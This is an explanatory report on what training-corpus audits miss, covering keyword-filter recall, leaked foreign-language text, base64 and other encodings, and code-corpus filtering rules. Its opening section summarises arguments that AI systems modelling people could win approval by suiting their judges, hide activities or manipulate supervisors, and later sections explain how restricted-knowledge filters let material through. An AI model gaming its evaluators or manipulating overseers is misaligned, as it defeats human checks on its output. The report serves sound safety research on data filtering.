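# What Corpus Audits Miss in Other Languages, Encoded Text, Images, Tables, Logs and Behavioural Data

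## How a corpus audit works and what it passes unread

A language model learns from a training corpus, a body of text and other data that can run to hundreds of billions of tokens, the word fragments a model takes as input. Developers usually want a broad corpus, but sometimes they deliberately leave a subject out, which makes it a restricted corpus. The subject is usually dangerous knowledge, such as the laboratory biology of viruses. A less common proposal is to leave out human-related content, which is data that describes human beings or records what they did, said or chose. The model would then learn mathematics, science or engineering from the remaining data. A corpus audit is a search of the training data, by machine, by hand or both, for content that should not be in it.

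One argument for keeping people out of a corpus is that human approval of the system's output is then better evidence that the output is good. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) considers AI systems that contain a human model, a representation that lets them predict people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Its example is a system that designs mass transit for a new city. When tested on invented city data, the system produces designs that look sensible and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. If the system knows about transit and little about people, a design that looks good to a person probably is good, since the system had no way to aim for that person's approval. If it also has an accurate model of what people approve of, their approval is weaker evidence, because a design can earn it by suiting the judges. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as the loss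 of an independent audit, and compare it to a student who revises from past tests instead of the material. They grant that leaving people out does not cure the problem, because engineers who reject bad designs and debug the system until one passes are also selecting for designs that fool them, though the pressure is weaker.

The other worry is manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of people can predict what mistakes they will make and what they will overlook, which makes it easier to hide an activity, break into a secure computer or persuade a supervisor. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system with accurate human models is close in design to one that uses them to manipulate, so an ordinary programming error could do more harm there than in a system that models only theorems. They offer these as reasons for caution, not as a decisive case, and they list difficulties on the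 other side, including that even abstract tasks carry traces of the people who set them. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, analysed a training plan of this kind called STEM AI, in which a model learns only from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics while its developers use transparency tools to check that its reasoning stays within those problems. The benefit in each case depends on the corpus containing no information about people, which somebody has to verify.

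### The tools, and how developers score them

The tool that needs the least compute is a keyword list, a fixed set of words or phrases whose presence flags a document. A program can check an entire corpus against one by plain string matching. A topic classifier, a trained model that scores how likely a text is to be about a given subject, needs more compute per document but can use context, which string matching cannot. Many pipelines first apply a language identifier, a program that labels a line or document with its language. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model for mobile phones, uses such labels to select German pages during download, then runs its word lists on the remaining pages.

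Developers judge a detector for an audit mainly by its recall, the share of the content sought that it finds:

recall = target documents flagged ÷ all target documents

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are on the subject. An auditor can estimate it on any corpus by reading a sample of the flagged documents. Recall is harder to estimate because its denominator includes documents that nobody has found. Developers therefore measure it on a test set whose labels they already know, and the result holds for the real corpus only to the extent that the test set resembles it. Where the two differ, the detector may have a blind spot, which is a kind of data on which its recall is far below the reported figure.

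### A filter for biology, step by step

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a keyword filter more fully than any published account of a filter for text about people. The researchers wanted language models that lack knowledge related to biological weapons. Their main corpus was a collection of 409,935,485 English web pages, containing about 500 billion tokens.

They built the keyword list from 15,231 scientific papers labelled in an existing benchmark as relevant to biological threats. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from each paper, then checked that each term, on its own, related to biological risk. The researchers compared how often each term occurs in these papers and in general biology papers, and kept it only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the threat-related papers. That left 6,178 terms, including "phlebovirus", "viral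 assembly" and "canarypox virus".

The pipeline then checks each document in the corpus against the list. Documents that contain two or more of the terms go to a topic classifier, which the researchers had trained on 198,184 labelled documents. Documents that contain fewer than two stay in the corpus without further review. These made up 91.58% of the pretraining documents, or roughly 375 million. The researchers chose this design to save computation. String matching takes very little, and building and running the whole pipeline took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. In a stricter version, the researchers dropped the classifier and deleted every document that contained two or more of the terms.

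The classifier checks only the documents that the list flags, so a target document is removed from the corpus only if both stages flag it. The recall of the pipeline is therefore the recall of the list multiplied by the recall of the classifier on the documents the list sends it, and a better classifier does not help catch documents that the list misses.

O'Brien and colleagues report a recall of 98.02% for the list. The target documents were 2,444 of the scientific papers and 7,338 articles, lectures and exams that a smaller language model had rewritten from such papers. These rewrites made up about three quarters of the target documents and were meant to add variety. But the instructions for the articles and lectures told the model to keep all technical terminology, which is what the list matches, so the rewrites changed the style of the papers but were designed to keep their vocabulary.

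A second version of the test added real web pages, including 1,027 on the target subject, and recall rose from 98.02% to 98.21%. The researchers had drawn these pages from documents the list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them. Counting all 1,027 as found reproduces the rise exactly. The test included no other web pages, so it doesn't show how much the list misses on the web.

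O'Brien and colleagues state that they did not measure their filters on the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would be a large job. Instead, they infer sufficient recall from the filtered models' poor scores on biology questions. That inference is fair for their purpose, since the questions test the knowledge they wanted to remove. They also note that the classifier was trained only on English, and suggest this as a cause of errors on translation exercises. The 98% figure applies to labelled English text, mostly papers and rewrites of papers, so anyone who uses the design to build a corpus without people would need a comparable test of what a model knows about people.

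Other filters have a similar weakness. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) wrote a keyword list to find text about AI systems and hostile non-human minds. They labelled 529 documents, including 230 of the sort they most wanted to remove, and aimed to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The final list caught all 230 and flagged 9.30% of the data. Because the list was designed to catch those documents, its 100% recall on them is not an estimate of its recall on others. Many of the labelled web pages had also come from a search for science-fiction terms. Tice and colleagues built the list for research and say that rules like theirs are probably unsuitable for production models.

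Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, had no labelled documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless ones. On this synthetic set the best detector, a large model working from written instructions, scored 0.96 on a measure that combines precision and recall. On real training data, however, adding this detector as a second stage after a smaller classifier gave a worse filter than the smaller classifier alone. The researchers suspect that real documents differ from the synthetic ones. Test scores can therefore overstate how well a filter works in practice, even on ordinary text without encodings or images.

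### Keeping by default

The pipeline keeps any document that matches nothing in the biology list. This is sensible when the document is about another subject, such as cooking or football. But a document about biology can also fail to match if it is in a form that the list has no entries for. The pipeline keeps both kinds of document, and its output doesn't distinguish between them.

The list can catch some biology in other languages because it includes Latin species names such as *Aedes albopictus* and labels such as "s100a8", which look the same in a German paper as in an English one. Text about people is harder to catch this way because it uses ordinary words ("promised", "ashamed", "his sister") that change completely from one language to the next. A list broad enough to catch text about people would also flag a large part of the English web, so a developer who wanted a corpus without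 such text would more likely begin with mathematics, code, measurements and data files, where a list of English words has the least to match.

The alternative is to hold back data the detector can't read. The detector has a declared range, such as English prose, and a program first checks whether each document falls within it. Documents outside the range go into a holding area and enter the corpus only after somebody has decoded, translated or transcribed them and run the detector on the result.

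Quality filters for general-purpose models already tend to remove some of the material that an audit cannot read. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025) removes web documents with too few letters and digits, strips lines with too many digits, and then discards what its English filter rejects; 38.7 billion of 252.6 billion documents survived all the steps. *From Data to Device* also drops lines with little natural language. These rules are designed to keep fluent text, and they match the needs of an audit only by luck. For example, a minimum share of letters and digits does not exclude Base64, a way of writing any bytes with 64 printable characters, because it consists almost wholly of letters and digits. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) cautiously excludes records that its software cannot parse, but omits them from its rejection statistics, so those statistics don't show how much material was unreadable.

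A strict rule of holding back documents the detector can't read would set aside much of the tables, instrument logs and papers in other languages that are useful to a model meant to learn science, until somebody paid to convert them. The rule also works only when software can tell that a document is outside the detector's range. Software may mistake Hindi in Latin letters for English with odd spelling, and a well-formed table of purchases opens without an error that would flag it.

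### One fact in six forms

Suppose Meera bought a ring and returned it, and an auditor has a keyword list for detecting text about people. The list contains common first names and English words such as "bought", "returned", "angry" and "brother". As with the biology filter, a document with fewer than two matches stays. The table shows the invented fact about Meera in six forms.

| Form | What the file holds | Matches | Outcome |
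|---|---|---|---|
| English sentence | Meera bought a ring and returned it. | 3 | Flagged |
| Hindi in Latin letters | Meera ne angoothi khareedi aur lauta di. | 1 (the name) | Kept |
| Base64 | TWVlcmEgYm91Z2h0IGEgcmluZyBhbmQgcmV0dXJuZWQgaXQu | 0 | Kept |
| Scanned form | Pixels that show the sentence in handwriting | 0 | Kept |
| Table row | 8841, Meera, ring, 13-02, RET 14-02 | 1 (the name) | Kept |
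| Click log | u8841 e4 i553 13-02; u8841 e7 i553 14-02 | 0 | Kept |

The Hindi, the base64 and the scan each contain a complete description of what Meera did. Known operations can recover it: translation for the Hindi, decoding for the base64, and optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into text, for the scan. The keyword list then works as intended. The table row takes slightly more effort because its meaning depends partly on column headings that may be thousands of lines higher up or in a separate file, but a person with the headings could write the English sentence from it. A personal-data detector, which finds details such as names, addresses and identity numbers, might also pick out the name. In all these cases the format hides a description that an audit can find by converting the data before searching it.

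Even with every code explained, the click log reads only "user 8841 bought item 553 on 13 February and sent it back on 14 February". Nobody wrote a description of Meera, so decoding the log can't produce one. This is a behavioural record, data that stores people's actions, such as moves, clicks or purchases, without describing the people. An auditor could add "sent back" to the list and search the explained version, but real logs contain codes rather than explanations, and a chess game or a series of bids has no words about conduct to search for.

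Such records still fall within the original worry, because Kumar and Garrabrant list observed behaviour, along with stated preferences and approval, as a source from which a system can learn a human model. A model trained to predict the next line of the log would do better with an estimate of how often user 8841 changes her mind. That estimate is a latent variable, a quantity that helps to predict the data but is never written in it. Experiments would have to show whether training produces such estimates. Auditors need to identify behavioural records by their origin rather than by the words in the file, and they can establish that origin only from documentation of where the data came from.

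### How a small blind spot comes to dominate

A few odd formats can matter a lot even if the detector is excellent on ordinary prose. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose a corpus contains 10 billion tokens of human-related content, 95% of it in English prose and 5% in other forms. The detector finds 98% of the content in English prose and 10% of the content in other forms.

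| | Tokens present | Recall | Tokens missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | 9.5 billion | 0.98 | 190 million |
| Other forms | 0.5 billion | 0.10 | 450 million |
| Total | 10 billion | 0.936 | 640 million |

Overall recall is the average of the two recalls weighted by volume, 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.936, which still looks high. But the other forms make up 5% of the content before filtering and about 70% of what remains afterward. A developer who had tested the detector only on English prose would expect it to miss 200 million tokens, when it would actually miss more than three times as many.

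Under these assumptions, the other forms need to make up only about 2.2% of human-related content to supply half of what is missed. Perfect recall on English prose would still leave 450 million tokens missed, while raising recall on the other forms from 0.10 to 0.50, with English unchanged, would leave 440 million. Developers usually work on the detector they can test, which is the English one, but in this example even perfecting it would help slightly less than that partial improvement on the other forms.

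The result depends on two invented inputs, the 5% share of the content in other forms and the 0.10 recall on them. If other forms made up only 0.1% of the content, they would hardly matter. If recall on them were zero, as it is for a keyword search of base64 text, they would matter somewhat more than the table shows.

Recall also doesn't determine how common the subject is in the filtered corpus, because developers generally refill a corpus after removing documents. Tice and colleagues replaced flagged documents with repeats of retained ones, so 453.5 billion distinct tokens filled a budget of 500 billion, and any document the list had missed could also be repeated. Refilling has a larger effect when the subject is common. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, give a formula for chess games, about 94% of which contain a check,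 when a filter discards games with checks and draws replacements from the same supply. More generally, if a share p of documents contains the subject and the filter has recall r, the subject's density falls to (1 − r) ÷ (1 − pr) of what it was. With a recall of 0.98, a subject found in 1% of documents falls to about 2% of its original density, while checks in chess fall only to about 26%. People are a common subject in general web text, much closer in frequency to checks in chess than to the subject found in 1% of documents.

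## Counts of other languages in English training corpora

When developers call a web corpus English, they usually mean that a filter has removed the pages it scored as another language. Some non-English text gets past the filter, and an English keyword list finds almost nothing in it. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, made the count that later work builds on. It covered six standard corpora for training English models: English Wikipedia, BookCorpus (books), Stories (narrative text), and three larger web collections, OpenWebText, CC-News and C4.

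The researchers labelled every line with fastText, a language identifier, and counted a line as non-English if another language scored above 0.6 for confidence. C4 was too big to process whole, so they labelled its first 50 million documents, about 14% of it, and projected the total. The last column of the table comes from a manual check.

| Corpus | Estimated non-English tokens | Share of corpus | Flagged lines with no foreign text (of 200) |
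|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 322,000 | 0.04% | 28 |
| Stories | 682,000 | 0.01% | 77 |
| English Wikipedia | 983,000 | 0.05% | 25 |
| OpenWebText | 18.6 million | 0.3% | 18 |
| CC-News | 201 million | 1.5% | 6 |
| C4 | 406 million | 0.2% | 4 |

Other languages make up a tiny share of English training corpora but still account for a large number of tokens. C4 contained an estimated 406 million tokens of non-English text even after its developers had run a classifier to exclude it. Blevins and Zettlemoyer point out that a residue under 1% is well within the error rate of a good language classifier, and they doubt that anybody can clean a web corpus completely.

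RoBERTa, an English model from 2019, was trained on all of these corpora except C4. Together they held 222 million non-English tokens, or 0.78% of its training data. In Blevins and Zettlemoyer's full listing, Albanian is the largest non-English language in that data, with 42.5 million tokens, nearly all from CC-News. Spanish has 40.3 million, German 37.8 million and Romanian 30.2 million. An auditor who translated a keyword list into Spanish, German and French would have covered about 40% of the non-English text.

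### What the flagged lines contained

To see what the identifier had flagged, the researchers read 200 randomly chosen flagged lines from each of the six corpora and gave each line one of six codes. The totals for each code across all six corpora are below.

| Code | Meaning | Lines (of 1,200) |
|---|---|---|
| NE | Only non-English text | 921 |
| BiL | English and another language together | 66 |
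| Trans. | English and its translation | 19 |
| Ent. | Mainly English, with foreign names or titles | 36 |
| En | Only English | 124 |
| XX | No natural language | 34 |

The 158 En and XX lines are false alarms, and they are concentrated in certain corpora. In Stories they make up 77 of the 200 lines, so the estimate of 682,000 tokens there could be well above the true figure. Many of the false alarms are short snippets of dialogue or non-standard English, such as "Dere's buzzards circlin' ova dem trees" from BookCorpus. In CC-News and C4, which hold most of the foreign text, false alarms are only 3% and 2% of the sample, so the large totals are more reliable. The coders recorded whether a line was foreign but not whether fastText had identified the right language, so the figure for Albanian is less certain than the overall total.

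Foreign lines that fastText labelled as English are harder to count. The researchers read only the lines it had flagged as foreign, and the study doesn't estimate how many it missed. Some of the missed lines are probably mixed, because an identifier gives each line one label, and a long English sentence with a few French words will normally be labelled "English". The 121 mixed lines in the sample were flagged because their foreign part was large or unusual enough to change the label. The token counts presumably include the English words on those lines, which raises the estimate of foreign text, while the missed lines lower it. It is unclear from this data which effect is larger, and the accuracy of identifiers varies considerably between languages.

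### Does so little text teach a model anything?

Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested whether English models had learned other languages. In one test, models filled in hidden words in Wikipedia articles in about 40 languages and were scored in bits per character, where lower is better. BERT, whose training data held only 1.3 million non-English tokens, scored 2.51 bits worse than models built to be multilingual. RoBERTa scored 0.87 bits worse.

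The researchers also tested part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, on labelled sentences in each language. RoBERTa's probes scored an average of 12.5 points below those of XLM-R, a multilingual model. When the researchers instead retrained the whole model on the tagging task, the gap shrank to 2.65 points.

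Tagging scores need careful interpretation because the probe itself learns from labelled text in the target language. A crude baseline based on each word's usual tag scores 90.7% in Spanish and 91.9% in Persian. The smaller RoBERTa model's training data contained 40.3 million Spanish tokens and 37,200 Persian tokens. The model scored 97.7% in Spanish and 67.7% in Persian, the latter far below the baseline.

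The main evidence is the correlation, across languages, between a model's score and the amount of that language in its training data. For RoBERTa, the rank correlation is about 0.67 to 0.69 on filling in words, 0.59 to 0.67 with probes and 0.51 after retraining on the task. Grammatical similarity to English, a rival explanation, correlates with scores at only about 0.26 to 0.35. The correlations with quantity are weaker for BERT, at 0.26 to 0.37, and for T5, the model trained on C4, at 0.13.

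The researchers partly attribute T5's weak result to its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It replaces characters it doesn't recognize with a placeholder, and in Arabic, Greek, Persian and Hindi Wikipedia text, more than 40% of the tokens became placeholders. RoBERTa's tokenizer works on raw bytes, so it loses nothing. A count of the text in a corpus can therefore overstate how much of it reaches the model, but an auditor would need to check the tokenizer before assuming that it does.

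The study does not include a model retrained on clean text. Languages that leak heavily into English corpora tend to have a big presence on the web, and many of them share an alphabet and vocabulary with English, which the measure of grammatical similarity would not capture. Blevins and Zettlemoyer call retraining on verified English the obvious next step, but explain that it is difficult because the classifiers make mistakes and the corpora are too large to check by hand.

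### Scraps of French in GPT-2's training data

OpenAI had observed the same effect three years earlier. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Radford, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they deliberately removed non-English pages from this corpus, called WebText. They nevertheless tested the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, on translation by showing it a few English sentences paired with French ones, then giving it a new sentence to complete in the same pattern.

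Radford and colleagues scored GPT-2's translations with BLEU, which measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human reference on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing words one at a time using an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 from French into English, better than several systems designed to learn translation without paired examples, although the best of those systems at the time scored 33.5. Radford and colleagues attribute the higher score to the model's strong command of English. This direction matters more to an auditor because a model that can get the sense of French text can learn from whatever French text the corpus contains.

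The score surprised the researchers, so they ran a language detector over WebText. It found 10 megabytes of French, or 0.025% of the corpus, about 500 times less than earlier work on unsupervised translation had typically used. They also printed six passages from English pages that happen to contain a translation. In one, a speaker complains about the word "perfume" and says the French "parfum" is somewhat better. Another quotes a political candidate's deleted post in French, followed by the English. If the detector gave each page a single label, it would have counted passages like these as English, and the 10 megabytes would not include them.

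Passages like these are a smaller problem for an audit than they look, because the English around them is about people. A filter that drops whole documents with human-related content would probably drop the French too. Whole lines and pages in another language are harder to catch because they have no English around them to trigger the filter.

### Accidental translations in PaLM

The passages in WebText are anecdotes. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) counted the translations in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Nobody had put these translations there on purpose. However, PaLM's 780 billion tokens were multilingual by design, so this is not a count of leakage into an English corpus.

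Briakou and colleagues identified the language of each token instead of each line. They called a stretch of training text bilingual if it contained a run of English and a run of one of 44 other languages, and 1.4% of stretches qualified. A second program then compared sentences within those stretches by meaning to find likely translations. It found at least one pair in 0.34% of all stretches and over 30 million pairs in total, with thousands even for the rarest languages. Briakou and colleagues treat the total as a lower bound because they counted only whole sentences paired with English.

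They also read 100 of the English–French cases. Five were detection errors, 20 contained translations, and 20 contained text that was related in meaning but not translated. The other 55 had no such relation. Of these, 10 showed people switching languages in conversation, 21 contained names and references in the original language, and 24 contained unrelated text that shared a web page.

They found that the number of bilingual stretches for a language correlates at 0.944 with the number of stretches wholly in that language. An auditor who has counted whole documents in Romanian, for example, which is the easier task, could therefore roughly guess how much Romanian is mixed into English documents.

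Briakou and colleagues also did some of the retraining that Blevins and Zettlemoyer had called for. They trained small versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, removing one kind of data at a time and replacing it with other data. Passages containing translations made up only 0.5% of the training examples. Without them, the smaller model's score for translating from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English fell from 12.5 to 5.1 BLEU. The larger model's score fell less, from 24.0 to 22.2.

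They then trained both sizes on only the English part. The smaller model scored 1.1, which means it could barely translate, but the larger one still scored 17.3. The ability was limited to languages written in the Latin alphabet. The researchers suggest that either foreign text had slipped past their language identifier or the model was using words and letters the languages share. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because they made the English set with the same sort of imperfect tool that every developer uses. But it does show that a filter which nearly removes an ability from a small model may leave much of it in a larger one.

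### Counts in newer corpora

The corpora in the 2022 study are old, and developers now train on much larger ones such as FineWeb and DCLM. Nobody appears to have repeated the line-by-line count on either, though a few partial measurements exist.

According to *FineWeb2* (2025), FineWeb keeps a document if fastText gives English a score of at least 0.65, and about 40% of the documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, pass. The score measures confidence that the document as a whole is in English, so it does not strictly limit how much of the document may be in another language.

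Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, come closest to a current count. They combined 60 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, with 60 billion each of German, Spanish and French from FineWeb2. They scored every sentence with fastText, selected the 5% of documents that seemed to mix languages, and used a large language model to confirm which ones did. Mixed documents made up 2.8% of the English–German data, 1.6% of the English–Spanish and 2.4% of the English–French. These percentages don't measure the amount of foreign text in FineWeb itself, because they cover both halves of each pair and count a German page with an English menu the same as an English page with a German menu.

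In their training experiments, models trained without the mixed documents scored 9.8 BLEU on translation, compared with 22.3 for models trained with them. Putting back only the documents with translations, about 14% of the mixed ones, raised the score to 20.2. Removing the mixed documents affected other cross-language abilities much less. Scores for answering a question in one language from a passage in another fell by about 10% on average, and scores on understanding and reasoning changed by at most 4%. A developer who removed every bilingual page would therefore get a model that was worse at translation but could still use most of what it had learned in either language.

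Checks of whole documents tend to give reassuring results. For *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), annotators inspected small samples of web documents by hand, and all the sampled documents labelled English were in English. This is consistent with the findings above, since a document can be in English and still contain a paragraph of Polish.

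The evidence for DCLM is indirect. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports scores for a model with 1 billion parameters trained only on DCLM-Edu, an English corpus. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the model got 67.6% right in English, 35.1% in Spanish, 33.8% in French and 31.9% in Portuguese. Guessing would give about 25%. The model has learned something it can use in Spanish, but names, numbers and scientific words shared with English could account for a good part of its ten-point margin over guessing.

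When developers keep a corpus private, outsiders can still estimate its language mix by sampling the model's output. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) describes generating 100,000 passages of 1,000 tokens each from an empty prompt, labelling the language of each passage, and using the resulting mix as the estimate. The method works better for languages with a sizeable share, because rare ones appear in few passages. If the output matched the corpus exactly, a language with 0.15% of the data, as Albanian had in RoBERTa's, would appear in about 150 passages, and one with 0.01% in about ten. The method also requires a finished model, so the audit comes too late to change the corpus.

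### When languages align without shared text

All these studies treat leaked text as the way a model connects one language to another. If it were the only way, a thorough enough language filter would prevent the connection, but Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* that it isn't. They compared small models that other researchers had trained separately, each on about a gigabyte of text in a single language, with no shared data or vocabulary.

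Researchers gave two models the same sentences, each model in its own language, and measured whether sentences that sit close together inside one model also sit close together inside the other. The similarity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.78 over 36 language pairs. It fell to 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences out of alignment. They also used roughly 4,000 translated sentence pairs per language pair to find a rotation that would turn one model's internal representations into the other's. The rotation led to the right translation for 88.7% of new sentences, compared with 0.2% without it.

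The last experiment tested whether the rotated representations carry usable content. The researchers took the English model's internal state at the name of a country in a sentence about its capital, rotated it, and inserted it into another model that was completing the same sentence about a different country. In the German model, this raised the probability of the inserted country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with about half for a random state and 98% for the German model's own state. Across five target languages, the rate for rotated states ranged from 66% to 85%. Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the prediction, but their measure counts any rise in probability, even if the prediction doesn't change.

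English text leaked into the non-English corpora could explain the alignment, so the researchers checked 5,000 sampled lines per language with a newer language identifier, GlotLID. In the eight non-English corpora of the main analysis, English made up at most 0.1% of lines, or about 1 megabyte per gigabyte. The smallest models that had shown any measured alignment were trained on 5 megabytes, so they conclude that the leaked English is too little to explain their findings. Noisier corpora for less-resourced languages contained more English, up to 1.54% in Swahili.

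The small sample doesn't undermine the argument. The highest figure, for Hindi, is based on five lines, so the true share could be as high as about 0.23%, but that is still under 5 megabytes. On one standard set of translated sentences, the Hindi model was also the least similar of the eight to the English one, whereas leakage would predict that it was the most similar. One weakness is that the audit labels whole lines, so it would miss scraps like those in WebText. Briakou and colleagues also found that translations have an effect out of proportion to their volume, which a comparison in megabytes doesn't account for.

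The two sets of findings can both be right. An English model can't learn Albanian words that never appear in its training data, and leaked text is one source of them. But if the internal layout of one language already resembles that of another, a model would learn a lot from a little leaked text, which would help explain how GPT-2 learned some French from 10 megabytes of it.

Alignment removes one reason for an auditor to treat foreign text as harmless. A few million tokens of Romanian gossip in a corpus of English mathematics would probably teach the model about people in English as well as in Romanian. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest this, as does Shao and colleagues' finding that most cross-language abilities survive the removal of every bilingual document. Deleting translations, or even filtering individual tokens, would not isolate the remaining foreign text. It is safer to count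 human-related content the same way in any language. The evidence is indirect, however, because the tests used small models and facts about capitals, landmarks and authors rather than how people behave, and the researchers supplied the translated sentences that made the rotation possible.

### How much of it is about people

These studies count text by language and don't record whether it is about people. The examples they print tend to be. A Swedish line from OpenWebText is about intuitions of right and wrong, and a Greek line from BookCorpus says that a woman couldn't pay. Shao and colleagues traced much of the language mixing in their English–French data to Pinterest, forums and shopping sites, where people write about themselves. But researchers pick examples to illustrate a point, and a list of websites doesn't show how much of the text is about people.

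The measured shares of foreign text can replace the invented 5% in the earlier calculation of missed content. Suppose again that the detector finds 98% of human-related content in English and none in other languages, and that foreign text is about people as often as English text is. With C4's share of 0.2%, other languages would supply about a tenth of the human-related content that the detector misses. With RoBERTa's 0.78% they would supply 28%, and with CC-News's 1.5% a little over 40%. In a restricted corpus, other languages could supply more or less of the missed content, depending on whether the steps that removed English text about people also removed the foreign pages.

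The assumption about subject matter is the weakest of the three and the easiest to replace with data. Blevins and Zettlemoyer's coders already read 200 flagged lines per corpus. If they had also noted whether each line was about a person, with a translator's help where needed, they could have estimated the share of flagged lines about people in each corpus to within about 7 percentage points.

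## Encoded strings and data files in published training sets

Anyone who reads Romanian can tell that a Romanian page is about a divorce, but nobody can tell this from the same page in base64 without decoding it, which a computer can do instantly. Encoded strings are common in technical data because they are used to carry images, fonts and other binary content in formats that accept only text, such as web pages and configuration files. A corpus meant to exclude people would probably consist largely of technical data, so these strings matter more there than in a general corpus.

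### Why a keyword search fails on base64

A computer stores each English letter as one byte, or eight bits. Base64 takes three bytes at a time, splits their 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes each group as one of 64 characters: A to Z for the values 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the ten digits for 52 to 61, then + and /. The steps for the letters "hum" are as follows.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
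| Bytes for h, u and m | 01101000 01110101 01101101 |
| The same bits in groups of six | 011010 000111 010101 101101 |
| The groups as numbers | 26, 7, 21, 45 |
| The numbers as characters | a, H, V, t |

The remaining letters, "an", fill only two bytes. The encoder adds zeros to complete the last group of six and writes = where the fourth character would go, so the whole word becomes `aHVtYW4=`.

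Half of the characters in Base64 text mix bits from two neighbouring letters, so a word's encoding depends on where the word starts within a group of three bytes.

| Text | Base64 | Part that depends only on "human" |
|---|---|---|
| "human" | `aHVtYW4=` | `aHVtYW` |
| " human" (after one space) | `IGh1bWFu` | `h1bWFu` |
| "a human" | `YSBodW1hbg==` | `odW1hb` |

A fourth starting position would repeat the first, so three patterns find the word anywhere in a long string. An auditor could add all three to a keyword list, but the method soon fails. "HUMAN" in capitals needs three more patterns. Keyword searches often ignore capitalization and so treat `a` and `A` as the same, but they stand for different values in base64. Some software also splits long strings into lines, and a line break can fall in the middle of a pattern.

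Short words produce more false matches, and they are common in text about people. The word "her" determines only three characters of the base64 output at two of its three possible starting positions. Any given three-character sequence appears by chance about once in 262,000 characters of random base64, so an embedded one-megabyte photograph would produce about five false matches for each sequence.

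### Other encodings

Other encodings damage a search in different ways. The Russian word in the table, "мать", means "mother".

| Encoding | Example | Effect on a keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal, two digits per byte | human → `68756d616e` | One pattern is enough unless commas or prefixes separate the bytes |
| Percent-encoding, used in web addresses | a human → `a%20human` | English letters survive, but a whole-word search can miss "human" because a 0 now touches it |
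| Unicode escapes, common in JSON files | мать → `\u043c\u0430\u0442\u044c` | English usually survives; other alphabets become digits |
| HTML entities, used in web pages | José → `Jos&eacute;` | English usually survives; accented names don't match |
| Text read with the wrong character set | José → `JosÃ©` | English usually survives; accents and other alphabets turn to gibberish |
| Compression | No fixed form | No pattern works, because the bits for a word depend on the text around it |

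Several of these encodings leave English readable but hide other languages, which makes foreign text even harder to audit. Russian written in Unicode escapes is mostly digits and backslashes, so a language identifier may not label it as Russian.

Jupyter notebooks, files that combine code with its results, are a major source of base64 because they store each chart as a base64 image. Web pages can embed small images and fonts the same way. Test fixtures, the sample inputs programmers use to check software, may include encoded emails or documents. Configuration and data files hold certificates, keys and other binary values.

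Most of this encoded data has nothing to do with people, but some does. Many websites use login tokens with a base64 section that contains a user's identifier and sometimes a name. Email archives often encode senders' names that contain non-English letters. Encoded pictures can show faces or handwriting, which auditors can find only with tools that read images.

### What the builders of code corpora remove

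Builders of code corpora have dealt with these strings and files for years, and they publish their rules. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) started with inspection by hand. Eighteen volunteers evaluated 300 file extensions. The researchers asked them to look through 50 to 100 files and judge whether these were normal code written by people, as opposed to text, data or a single long generated line. The project dropped 36 extensions as a result. Such inspection finds common problems but misses rare ones. If 1% of files contain encoded personal data, a random sample of 100 files has a 37% chance of including none.

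The volunteers' findings led to automatic rules. One removed files with an XML header in the first 100 characters, because some supposed code extensions contained mostly XML. Another removed files with less than 25% letters to filter out large tables of numbers, though the researchers turned it off for languages where it deleted good code. For JSON, a common format for structured data, they kept only files of 50 to 5,000 characters with more than 50% letters. This removed about 70% of the JSON files and 98% of their volume. Similar rules for YAML, a configuration format, removed about 90% of its volume.

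The JSON rule removes a large amount of data, but the files it keeps may be the ones an audit most needs to check. About 4.75 million files remained, averaging roughly 1,200 bytes. A short file made mostly of letters is more likely to be a user profile or a few messages than a series of sensor readings. Li and colleagues then cut JSON and YAML to one gigabyte each so that the model would learn the formats without spending computation on memorizing the contents.

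Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, added a filter for encoded data. It searches for runs of at least 64 base64 characters, hexadecimal sequences of at least eight bytes, and runs of at least eight Unicode escapes. It deletes a file if any single match is longer than 1,024 characters or if the matches together make up more than 50% of the file. The researchers present it as one of several filters against generated files, data files and other low-quality training data.

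Later projects adopted these rules and added their own. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) first removed whole formats from their code collection, including CSV tables, JSON and SVG drawings (which they describe as mostly encoded shapes). They then applied the StarCoder2 filters and deleted any file in which at least 75% of the characters were digits.

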